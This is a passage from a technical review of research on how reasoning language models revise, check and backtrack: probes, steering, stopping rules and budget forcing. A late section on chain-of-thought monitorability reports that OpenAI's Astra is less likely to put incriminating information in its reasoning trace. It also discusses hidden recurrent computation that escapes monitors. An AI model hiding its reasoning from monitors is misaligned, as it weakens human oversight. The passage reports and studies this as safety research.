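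Tao and colleagues go too far in arguing that, in general, revision without outside information can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer. The question in a mathematics problem already determines the answer, so a second calculation can reduce uncertainty without new facts, as the conversion to decimal did in the base-16 trace. The people in the study also improved when they revised without outside information. The result is better read as a finding about five models and one kind of prompt, which attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator" and asked the model to agree or disagree. On another task, rating film reviews, a more neutral prompt sharply reduced the number of revisions and reduced some of the harm they did.

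In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) followed all three stages inside the trace. They gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, which encode an answer in pictures, character shapes and word placement. Language models labelled each trace for the current candidate answer, the clues behind it and whether they fit together. A state is better if it scores higher on these three points against the known solution.

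Models explicitly noticed a conflict in 11 to 78% of traces, but made no effective revision in 33 to 67% of those. When a model found a better state while reconsidering, it failed to adopt it in 8 to 60% of cases. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro found 1,084 better states and did not adopt 653 of them.

The ranking of models is not very reliable, because their visible traces differ so much in length. GPT-5.5 shows an average of 154 characters per puzzle, and Kimi K3 shows more than 19,000. GPT-5.5's low rate of missed ideas may only mean that its short summaries leave them out. A model also has no answer key, so an idea that the labels mark as better may not have looked better at the time.

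An intervention on two Qwen models helps to separate the stages. At points where a model had noticed a conflict while holding a wrong answer, Guo and colleagues removed its earlier reasoning but kept the puzzle, the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus then kept its wrong answer in 25.0% of 60 cases, down from 56.7%, but repairs rose only from 6 to 11. Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong answer in 9.1% of 44 cases, down from 47.7%, and repairs rose from 5 to 7. Without their earlier reasoning, both models abandoned the wrong answer more often, but they usually replaced it with another wrong one.

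With three fresh attempts instead of one, Qwen 3.7 Plus produced the right answer in 16 of the 60 cases but chose it in only 10 of those 16. Finding the right answer was therefore a larger obstacle here than choosing it. Removing the earlier reasoning also led to more errors in cases where the model had been right.

### A second attempt can pass for a repair

Most of this research uses questions with one right answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, instead asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Each new item had to have an obvious but wrong answer and couldn't copy a known question. When an item failed, the model wrote an explanation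 of the failure and advice for itself, then tried again.

The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but the models replaced only failed items, so the share could not fall. If each replacement had the same 23% chance of being valid as a first attempt, the total would reach 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or 41%. A plain second attempt would therefore produce nearly all of the gain. The experiment also tested a retry without advice, which did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

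The failed second attempts broke the same rule as before in 85.4% of cases, compared with the 74.7% the researchers expected by chance. In one case, o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads, wrongly claiming that it wasn't part of the test. On the second attempt, it submitted the same riddle with the same justification. The model could state the rule but did not recognise that the riddle broke it. The reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the other models.

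Tool use also lets researchers separate these stages, because an agent's actions show whether it responded to a fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 450 matched pairs of runs, each with a planted fault. The reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered no better.

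An agent can also finish the task without repairing the error. *SecondChance* (2026) tested error recovery in agents working in a simulated set of everyday apps. The agents completed the task in 84 runs after an error, but in 40 of those runs the original error was still there at the end.

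## Comparing written revisions with the model's internal state

Resampling shows how a revision affects the final answer, but not whether the model had already settled on an answer when it wrote "Wait". A model trained on traces full of revisions learns where words like "Wait" usually appear, so it can write one after settling on its answer. It can also change its answer without writing any such word.

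To check, researchers compare the text with the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Three methods estimate the final answer from an unfinished trace:

1. **A probe** reads the answer from the activations. It is a small classifier, and its training examples are activations from many traces, each paired with the answer the trace ended on.
2. **A forced answer**, the method described earlier, comes from the model itself.
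3. **A reader** sees only the text. It is another language model, which reports the answer the trace has indicated so far, or that there is none yet.

If the probe and the forced answer both give B from the first line, but a reader can't tell that the answer is B until the last line, the answer was settled long before the text showed it. If the probe, the forced answer, and the reader's guess improve together, the text shows the answer roughly as it emerges.

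### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reader. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and from the graduate-level GPQA-Diamond.

A probe that looked at a single token got no more than 32% of the answers right, where guessing gives 25%. The group therefore used an attention probe, which combines information from the whole trace so far. In simplified form,

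P(answer) = softmax(*W* · Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ),

where *h*ᵢ is the list of activations at token *i*, *a*ᵢ is the weight that the probe gives to that token, *W* turns the weighted sum into a score for each option, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The group trained it on MMLU-Redux traces cut at random points. Averaged over all positions in R1's traces for 528 new questions, the best probe predicted the final answer 88% of the time.

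On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were far better than chance from the start of the trace, and the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The group quantified this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace. In the table, 0 means that the internal method and the reader improved at the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
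|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern "performative" reasoning and the second genuine. The contrast is clear for R1 but weaker for gpt-oss-120b, where about half of the mismatch remains on the hard questions.

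One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability hardly changed.

"Performative" suggests a show put on for someone, but *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the group works, says that it doesn't mean deception. Some of the gap comes from the study's design. The group let the reader reply "N/A" so that it wouldn't work out the answer from its own knowledge, since any strong model could have guessed R1's answer to an easy recall question from the question alone. An answer that a probe can read early may also still change. When the group stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, R1 kept 96.7%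 of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux, so the remaining text was mostly, but not entirely, unnecessary.

The size of the model mattered too. The group repeated the MMLU-Redux test on distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the smallest, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were much alike, with a flat stretch followed by a late rise, while the full R1 reached high accuracy quickly. A question that a large model answers from memory may take a small one some working out. The small models were also closer to what the reader could infer, so their text was the better guide to their answers. (They differ from R1 in training as well as size, so size may not be the whole cause.)

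### Whether written doubt matches internal doubt

The same study compared the probe's confidence with how often R1 revised its reasoning. Gemini labelled steps in R1's MMLU-Redux traces as backtracking, sudden realisations or reconsiderations. In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Those traces contained 2.0 labelled steps per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest.

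So written doubt is more common when the answer is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large internal shifts. That is too strong, because if the two groups of traces were equally long, the confident ones would still contain about a quarter of all the revisions. The comparison is also between different questions, and hard questions produce both low confidence and more revision. A trace with many doubts therefore probably belongs to a question on which the model has low confidence, but the comparison doesn't show that any particular "Wait" marks an internal shift.

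The researchers looked for a local link between written revisions and shifts in the model's answer probabilities. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between one step and the next, and checked whether revisions clustered within ten steps of it. In R1's traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, the written revision seemed to come before the shift. Changing the window or the threshold altered these results substantially, so there is no reliable local pattern in either direction.

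In individual cases, the written revision can still closely match the probe's output. One question asks what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. R1's reasoning at first favoured the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and the text and the probe switched to another option at about the same time.

The lack of a local link may be partly due to the probe, which tracks four answer options, whereas most revisions in mathematics concern an intermediate result. In the number-base example, changing 54 to 56 is a real correction, but it might not change the output of a probe for the final answer until several steps later. Pooling over the whole trace could also make a sudden change harder to detect. A better test would train probes on the intermediate quantity being revised.

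### Reading correctness from the activations

A probe can also predict whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then merged the pieces until each contained one intermediate answer to the whole question. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked each answer right or wrong, and the probe predicted that mark from the last-layer activations at the last token of each piece. They tested QwQ-32B and five distilled versions of R1 on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles.

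The main measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was above 0.9, for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME. The paper reports that every probe scored above 0.7, but its results include a 0.67, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on logic puzzles. For the same Llama model, a probe trained on the MATH problems worked almost as well (0.83) on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On AIME it still ranked answers fairly well (0.76), but its probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average. A probe trained on GSM8K was barely better than guessing on the logic puzzles (0.56).

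These scores would mean less if the probe only detected whether a question was easy. If half the intermediate answers in a set come from easy questions and are right 95% of the time, and half come from hard questions and are right 45% of the time, a probe that detects only difficulty would reach an AUC of 0.80. It would still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

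Two of the results suggest that the probes detect more than the difficulty of the question. Probe accuracy for the Llama model on MATH rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece to 79% at the end, although the question's difficulty stayed the same. The same kind of probe also did much worse on an ordinary Llama model of the same size, even though difficulty should have been detectable there too. Neither result shows how much more the probes detect. The 79% is also unimpressive, because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so calling every answer right would have scored nearly as well. An AUC calculated separately for each question would show whether the probe can identify when a model should revise.

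Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode correctness but fail to use it, because they keep checking answers that the probe rates as almost certainly right. Consistent with this, stopping at such answers cut token use by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy. But the probe may be extracting a signal that the rest of the model cannot use.

### Steps that don't affect the answer

Probes show what information is present at a given point, but testing whether the model uses what it has written requires changing the text. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) made small random changes to the numbers in one step at a time, then forced an answer. They measured how much each change moved the probability of *y*\*, the answer the model gives after its full trace.

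They did this twice for each step *s*. The first time, everything before the step was intact, which tests whether the answer needs the step:

*N*(*s*) = P(*y*\* | earlier steps intact, *s* intact) − P(*y*\* | earlier steps intact, *s* altered)

The second time, they had also altered the numbers in all the earlier steps, which tests whether the step can lead to the answer without their support:

*S*(*s*) = P(*y*\* | earlier steps altered, *s* intact) − P(*y*\* | earlier steps altered, *s* altered)

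The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects, (|*N*| + |*S*|)/2. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier work is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when it isn't. The score is (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. The step was hardly necessary when the earlier work was intact, but it could make the answer much more likely without that work.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. On AIME, only 6.4% of steps from a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 scored above 0.3. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. Steps with high and low scores alternated within a trace, so there was no single point after which the text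 stopped mattering.

The model kept most of its accuracy when it answered without the lower-scoring half of the steps, but accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were deleted. So the score identifies text that the answer depends on.

Calling a step "decorative" goes further than this evidence supports. Forcing an answer measures a step's immediate effect, and the sentence-by-sentence resampling experiments showed that this misses the effects of plans and doubts, which work through what the model writes next. Changing numbers is also a poor test for sentences without numbers, such as "Wait, is that right?" A check that confirms a correct result should not change the answer while the earlier work is intact.

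The second measurement is more informative about checks. In one of the paper's examples, the earlier numbers are wrong and the check that follows is right, but the model still answers from the wrong numbers. Models did something similar in the rebus puzzles, where they found better ideas but did not adopt them.

### Making a model backtrack

If backtracking depends on something specific inside the model, changing that should change how often the model backtracks. Steering is a way to try this. Researchers average the activations from places where the model backtracks, subtract the average from other places, and get a direction **v**. While the model writes, they add a multiple of it to the activations **h** at a chosen layer:

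**h**′ = **h** + *α***v**

A positive *α* pushes the model towards backtracking and a negative one pushes it away. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) applied such directions to distilled versions of R1 on 50 new tasks. The models backtracked more often when the direction was added and less often when it was subtracted. Directions for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way.

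The direction does not appear to cause backtracking just by making words like "wait" more likely. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward and colleagues (2025) calculated which words each direction favours. The effective direction did not favour backtracking words, and the late-layer directions that did were worse at causing backtracking. The effective direction came from the base model's activations, before any reasoning training, but it caused backtracking only in the reasoning model.

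The base model already has an internal feature that reasoning training later connects to backtracking. This fits the history of "wait", which was present in several models before reinforcement learning made it more common. It is not yet known what the feature represents. It could be uncertainty, a detected conflict, or only a place in the text where a change of direction is natural. Since steering can produce backtracking on demand, a passage of backtracking doesn't prove that the model has found an error.

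In at least one narrow task, a model's written checks depend on identifiable components. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Switching off as few as three attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, stopped the model from verifying its answers. They found similar components in the base model and in a general R1 model.

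Zhao and colleagues instead steered whether the model uses a step it has already written. Their steering direction was the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. On AMC problems, they added this direction to an altered step that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model had been ignoring. This turned right answers into wrong ones in 55.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% for a random direction. Subtracting the direction made the model disregard a harmful step in 55.7% of cases, but a random direction did so in 26.9%, so about half of that effect may come from disturbing the model at all. Results for a Llama model were considerably weaker.

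They also tested cases where a model had written a correct check but still based its answer on its earlier mistakes. Adding the direction to the check recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of them. In these cases, the model had failed to adopt the correction, and an outside intervention could supply that step.

### The dispute over reading traces as thought

Some researchers think comparing a trace to a mind is a mistake. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that calling the text "thinking" implies that its steps resemble those a person would take, and that reading it therefore shows users how the model works. They consider this dangerous because it confuses people about what the models are and how to use them, and leads to questionable research. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) likewise argues that traces need not have a readable meaning, though they can have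 one and do improve performance. It considers relying on traces for safety monitoring in critical areas unwise until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens match internal computations.

The opposing case, that traces are worth reading, is based on the design of the transformer, the standard type of language model. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can do before it has to write something. A calculation that needs more steps has to go through the text. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives this as one of two reasons to read traces, the other being that models have difficulty keeping information out of them even when told to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google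 DeepMind, acknowledge that monitoring traces will miss some misbehaviour, but think it promising enough to preserve.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Hard problems force a model to compute through its text, but the words don't necessarily play the role in that computation that their ordinary meaning suggests. A trace can also be useful evidence without being a transcript of thought. The sides disagree mainly about how often the ordinary reading is correct, which can be measured. For R1, that reading was a good guide to the emerging answer on GPQA-Diamond and a poor one on MMLU-Redux, as the argument from limited depth predicts.

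Boppana and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both. Training rewards a right answer, so it favours text that is relevant and mostly true, but it does little to encourage the model to be brief or to say early on that the answer is settled. On that view, traces are more likely to run too long and reveal too little than to be outright false.

In studies of revision, the sceptics' warning applies mainly to words like "doubt", "realisation" and "aha". These words are harmless as labels for what a passage does in the text, but each needs a check of the kind described above when it is used to report what happened inside the model.

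### Reasoning outside the text

The argument from limited depth holds only while the model's depth stays limited. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind GPT-6 Astra would make less of the model's thinking visible. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), called the technique "recurrent depth". Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (2026) explains that the model runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. It produces no readable text between these repetitions.

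A model with 100 layers that runs a block of 25 of them five times has an effective depth of 100 + 4 × 25 = 200 layers. It could in principle reach a result, reject it and replace it while computing a single token. Labels, candidate answers and counts of "wait" would not capture that revision.

The main question is how much computation Astra can do without writing anything down. In a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra can do little hidden computation compared with what a written trace allows, since each of the trace's several thousand tokens allows another full pass through the layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, says that repeating layers doesn't in itself suppress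 the visible trace. It adds hidden computation before each token, as a larger model would, and the model may then need fewer written steps.

OpenAI accepts that Astra is harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its reasoning trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. This weakens Korbak's second reason, that models can't easily keep things out of the text. The overview doesn't mention recurrent depth. Gizmodo reports that Korbak, who works at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to greater capability and not to "architecture changes". OpenAI also told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

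Many of the critics worry less about Astra than about what comes next. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, fears that developers will scale the technique until models reason almost entirely without text. Redwood Research wants companies to publish externally verified figures on how much reasoning their designs allow outside the trace. This would help outsiders considerably, because they can't run probes on closed models.

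Some small research models already work entirely this way. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied models that improve a hidden state **z** by applying the same function again and again,

**z**ₜ₊₁ = *f*(**z**ₜ, problem),

until it stops changing. The final state encodes the solution. The main tests used four designs, on Sudoku, mazes, the arithmetic game Countdown, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

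The group started each model from many slightly different states and counted the repetitions until it settled. On easy problems, runs from neighbouring starting points took about equally long. On hard ones, a tiny change in the starting point could make a run many times longer, and a map of the settling times had fractal boundaries, with detail at every scale. The slow runs lingered near saddle points, which are states that attract the model from some directions and repel it in others. When decoded into puzzle form, these states were almost-correct attempts, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a path into a dead end.

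The group also followed a small model through training on systems of eight equations with eight unknowns. Early in training, the model settled smoothly, usually on a wrong solution. About 150,000 steps in, the wrong solutions became saddle points, which the model could leave rather than settle on, and accuracy rose abruptly. The long delays near wrong answers appeared at the same time.

This looks like a hidden counterpart of rumination, and it suggests that some slowness may come with the ability to revise. The paper makes the stronger claim that such slowdowns are inevitable when modern AI models work on hard problems. But its evidence comes mostly from models built to settle on a single solution, whereas a written trace doesn't settle in this way and involves random sampling at every token. Nobody has yet shown that R1, on its twentieth recheck, is stuck near an almost-correct answer in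 the same sense. Researchers could test this by decoding a probe's best guess at each step of the longest traces and measuring how close those guesses come to the right answer.

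## Deciding when to stop, continue or prompt a second look

While a reasoning model is still writing, a program can end the trace and ask for an answer, steer the model away from a recheck or a change of approach, or make it think again. Nobody knows at that point how the trace would have ended, so any rule for stepping in has to rely on how traces usually turn out, and at first sight the longest ones are usually wrong.

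### Long traces and wrong answers

Marjanović and colleagues drew 50 traces from R1 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On several problems, and on average over all 30, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. They call the best range of lengths a problem's "sweet spot". In multiplication, this pattern appeared only at intermediate difficulty, with numbers of seven to eleven digits. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, whatever the trace length, and almost always failed beyond twelve.

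The AIME comparison used traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty can't explain the curve. But cutting a long trace short might not help, because a trace often grows long when its first approach fails. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for one problem. In 80 of them the first approach works, the trace ends after 4,000 tokens, and 72 answers are right. The other 20 get stuck and run to 12,000 tokens, and 8 of those are right. Short traces are 90% accurate and long ones 40%. If a program stops every trace at 4,000 tokens, the 20 stuck traces end in guesses, of which perhaps 2 are right, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 74%.

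Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why long traces fail. In some, R1 takes a wrong approach and never finds a better one. In others, it finds the right answer, rejects it during a check and ends on a wrong one. Stopping early can save a correct answer only in the second case, so how much it improves accuracy depends on how common that case is.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured what happens when a model keeps reasoning after it reaches a right answer. They forced an answer every 512 tokens in MATH-500 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. In each trace, they took the first point within 2,048 tokens where the forced answer was right, regardless of how the trace later ended. They then let the model continue four times from each of these 379 points. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average,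 though all four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, only 47.9% of the new continuations were right, compared with 98.0% elsewhere.

The same study explains another falling curve, the accuracy of forced answers among traces that are still running. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, this fell by 8.3 points for the small model. The traces that kept going actually improved by 8.5 points. The average fell because the traces that finished early were mostly right, and their departure took 16.8 points off it. Zhou and colleagues found improvement within the surviving traces in all six models they tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. (With a limit of 16,384 tokens, tested on one model, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.)

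### Stopping early and skipping checks

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed token limit. Marjanović and colleagues cut off R1's reasoning at various lengths on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and asked for an answer from the unfinished work. R1 averaged 1,388 tokens without a limit, and nearly half of its output could be cut without much loss of accuracy.

A token limit that works for one model can be far too short for another. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) studied models whose trace and answer share one token limit. At 512 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.9% and a 27-billion-parameter one scored 18.4%, because the larger model wrote longer traces and finished 0.7% of them. With thinking turned off, the larger model scored 95.5%. Whether a trace finishes on its own is still a useful signal. The smaller model was right on 99.0% of the traces it finished and 31.8% of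 those it didn't, although much of that gap must come from easy questions needing fewer tokens.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* describes a more selective method, which skips individual checks and leaves changes of strategy alone.

1. Beforehand, GPT-5 finds rechecks in the model's earlier traces and labels each one by whether it corrected an error. This gives a collection of about 10,000 cases.
2. During generation, a small classifier spots sentences that begin a recheck.
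3. The program looks up the 30 most similar cases in the collection. If more than 80% of them corrected nothing, it inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further check and that it is time to move on.

The wording of that sentence matters, because a bare "No need to check" could set off another round of checking. The table gives the average change over five mathematics tests.

| Model | Tokens, all rechecks suppressed | Accuracy (points) | Tokens, selective method | Accuracy (points) |
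|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 | −8.6% | +0.5 |
| R1 distilled, 7 billion | −11.0% | −2.5 | −7.8% | −0.9 |
| QwQ-32B | −12.7% | −1.7 | −8.9% | +0.6 |

The 20.3% maximum saving given in the paper's abstract comes from the version that suppressed every recheck, on MATH-500. Accuracy, described there as maintained, fell by 0.6 points in that test. The selective method saved at most 16.8%. Suppressing the remaining rechecks saved only another three or four percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about two points. A small share of the checks therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, and similar past cases help to identify those checks.

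In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to control a separate reasoning model, which stays unchanged. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller reads the problem and the trace so far and chooses one of four actions: continue, think more concisely, skip to the essential steps, or stop and answer. Every action except "continue" adds a short prompt to the trace.

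The controller learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and 1 + 0.5*e* for a right one, where *e* runs from 0 for the longest right attempt at that question to 1 for the shortest. This reward still allows the controller to trade correctness for brevity, although Wen and colleagues designed it to prevent that. A policy that always produces the longest attempts, with accuracy *p*, gets an average reward of 2*p* − 1, while one that always produces the shortest, with accuracy *p*′, gets 2.5*p*′ − 1. These are equal when *p*′ = 0.8*p*, so switching from the longest attempts to the shortest could lower accuracy from 90% to 72% without changing the average reward. When the group doubled the bonus for brevity, accuracy on AMC problems dropped from 74.7% to 59.0%.

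With the standard reward, the controller cut the output of the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 by 53.3% over seven tests and raised its accuracy by 4.7 points. On Qwen3-14B, which was not part of its training, it cut output by 50.3% and raised accuracy by 2.9 points. It also intervened less on hard problems, choosing "continue" 65.8% of the time at the easiest level of MATH-500 and 77.2% at the hardest. Much larger general models did worse as controllers. With GPT-5.6 Luna in that role, the distilled model's accuracy on AMC fell from 73.5% without a controller to 53.0%.

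The savings look solid, but the gains in accuracy may come partly from a weak baseline. In *MetaCtrl*, Qwen3-8B scores 92.2% on MATH-500 and 63.3% on AIME 2024 without a controller, and 94.0% and 66.7% with one. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, the same model scores 95.8% and 74.6% without intervention, which is higher than either set of *MetaCtrl* results. A tighter length limit in *MetaCtrl* could produce this pattern, because a controller that shortens traces lets more of them finish. Differences in prompts or scoring could also produce it.

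Zhou and colleagues estimated how much accuracy stopping alone could add. A rule given the right answers, which stopped each trace at its best checkpoint, gained 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a 7-billion one. Each gain amounts to two more right answers, out of 110 traces for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. None of the practical rules they replayed raised accuracy while saving tokens. One popular rule, stopping when successive forced answers agreed, saved 42% of the smaller model's tokens but lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. This upper limit doesn't apply to *MetaCtrl* or to skipped checks, since these change what the model writes next, but it suggests that large gains from stopping alone are unlikely for models of this kind.

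### Discouraging changes of approach

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* that reasoning models drop good ideas too soon, which they call underthinking. This is nearly the reverse of the assumption behind early stopping, that models think too long. In their tests, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more changes of approach.

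To measure it, they split each wrong response into separate lines of thought and looked for the first one that could have led to the right answer. The underthinking score is

ξ = average over wrong responses of (1 − *T̂*/*T*),

where *T* is the length of the response and *T̂* is the length up to the end of that first promising thought. If no thought was promising, *T̂* = *T* and the response adds zero. In one response of 7,681 tokens by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ, the first promising thought ended at token 411, which gives a score of 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95.

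Two judge models that were given the right answer found at least one promising thought in more than 70% of wrong responses. But in a validation test, they also rated as promising 18.2% of the thoughts that had led to wrong answers. If such errors were independent, a response with six worthless thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one rated as promising. Judging errors could therefore explain most of the finding, and the score has the same problem.

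Their remedy subtracts α from the model's raw next-token score for every word that usually announces a switch, such as "alternatively", during the first β tokens of a new thought. They chose α = 3 and β = 600 after trying many settings on AIME 2022 and 2023. Subtracting 3 divides a word's odds by about 20, so a word with a 50% chance of coming next drops to about 5%.

| Model and test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Switch words before | Switch words after |
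|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1 distilled, 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, which is encouraging for a method that takes so little compute, but larger drops in switching didn't reliably bring larger gains. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came where the number of switch words fell least, and removing more than half of R1's switch words changed its accuracy by only one point. A prompt asking R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway barely reduced switching and lowered accuracy to 72.4%.

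*SmartSwitch* (2025), a later study of the same problem, stresses that switching is not a fault in itself. As ARBOR's puzzles showed, a penalty on words doesn't distinguish justified switches from premature ones, so it may keep a model working on a failed approach.

### Adding "Wait"

The best-known way to prompt more thought is budget forcing, which comes from s1, a 2025 project by Muennighoff and colleagues. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, if the model exceeds a token limit, the program ends the thinking and makes it answer. If the model tries to finish too early, the program removes the end-of-thinking marker and adds the word "Wait". The project's model, s1-32B, became more accurate as its thinking got longer, and the method's simplicity made it popular.

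Later tests were mostly unfavourable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer traces to the effect of cutting traces short. Cutting them lowers accuracy, so a graph that includes the shortened traces slopes upward even if adding "Wait" achieves nothing. In the paper's tests, adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, and on most problems the model just repeated its answer.

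In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy declined as the program kept adding "Wait", while running several separate attempts gave consistently better results. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) forced up to 20 continuations and also reported longer traces with lower accuracy. In its example, the forced restart makes the model reopen sub-problems it had already settled, and the trace drifts to a wrong answer. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. Adding "Wait" made the model write more but did not improve its accuracy.

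Longer thinking doesn't reliably improve accuracy on questions of fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models and found little or no gain for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on one test when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but only because the smaller budget had cut off their reasoning before it was complete. A model that lacks a fact usually won't find it by taking a second look at its own text.

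The experiments in which "Wait" helped a lot added it after a planted mistake or to the work of weak models, where there was more to repair, so they don't necessarily contradict these results.

### The rule behind these choices

Every decision to stop or continue compares two chances of success at the same point *x*. One is A(*x*), the chance that an answer forced now would be right. The other is V(*x*), the chance of a right final answer if the model continues. With *v* the value of a right answer, *c* the price of a token and *n* the expected number of further tokens, continuing is worthwhile while

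*v* · [V(*x*) − A(*x*)] > *c* · *n*.

For a second look at a finished answer, the repair rate *r* and the spoilage rate *s* give the difference directly. If the answer is right with probability *a*, then

V − A = (1 − *a*)*r* − *a* · *s*.

A 2,000-token check costs 8 cents at $40 per million tokens. At rates close to those measured in *REIN*, it would correct 12% of wrong answers and turn 1% of right answers wrong.

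| Chance the answer is already right | Repairs (points) | Spoiled (points) | Net gain (points) | Worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than |
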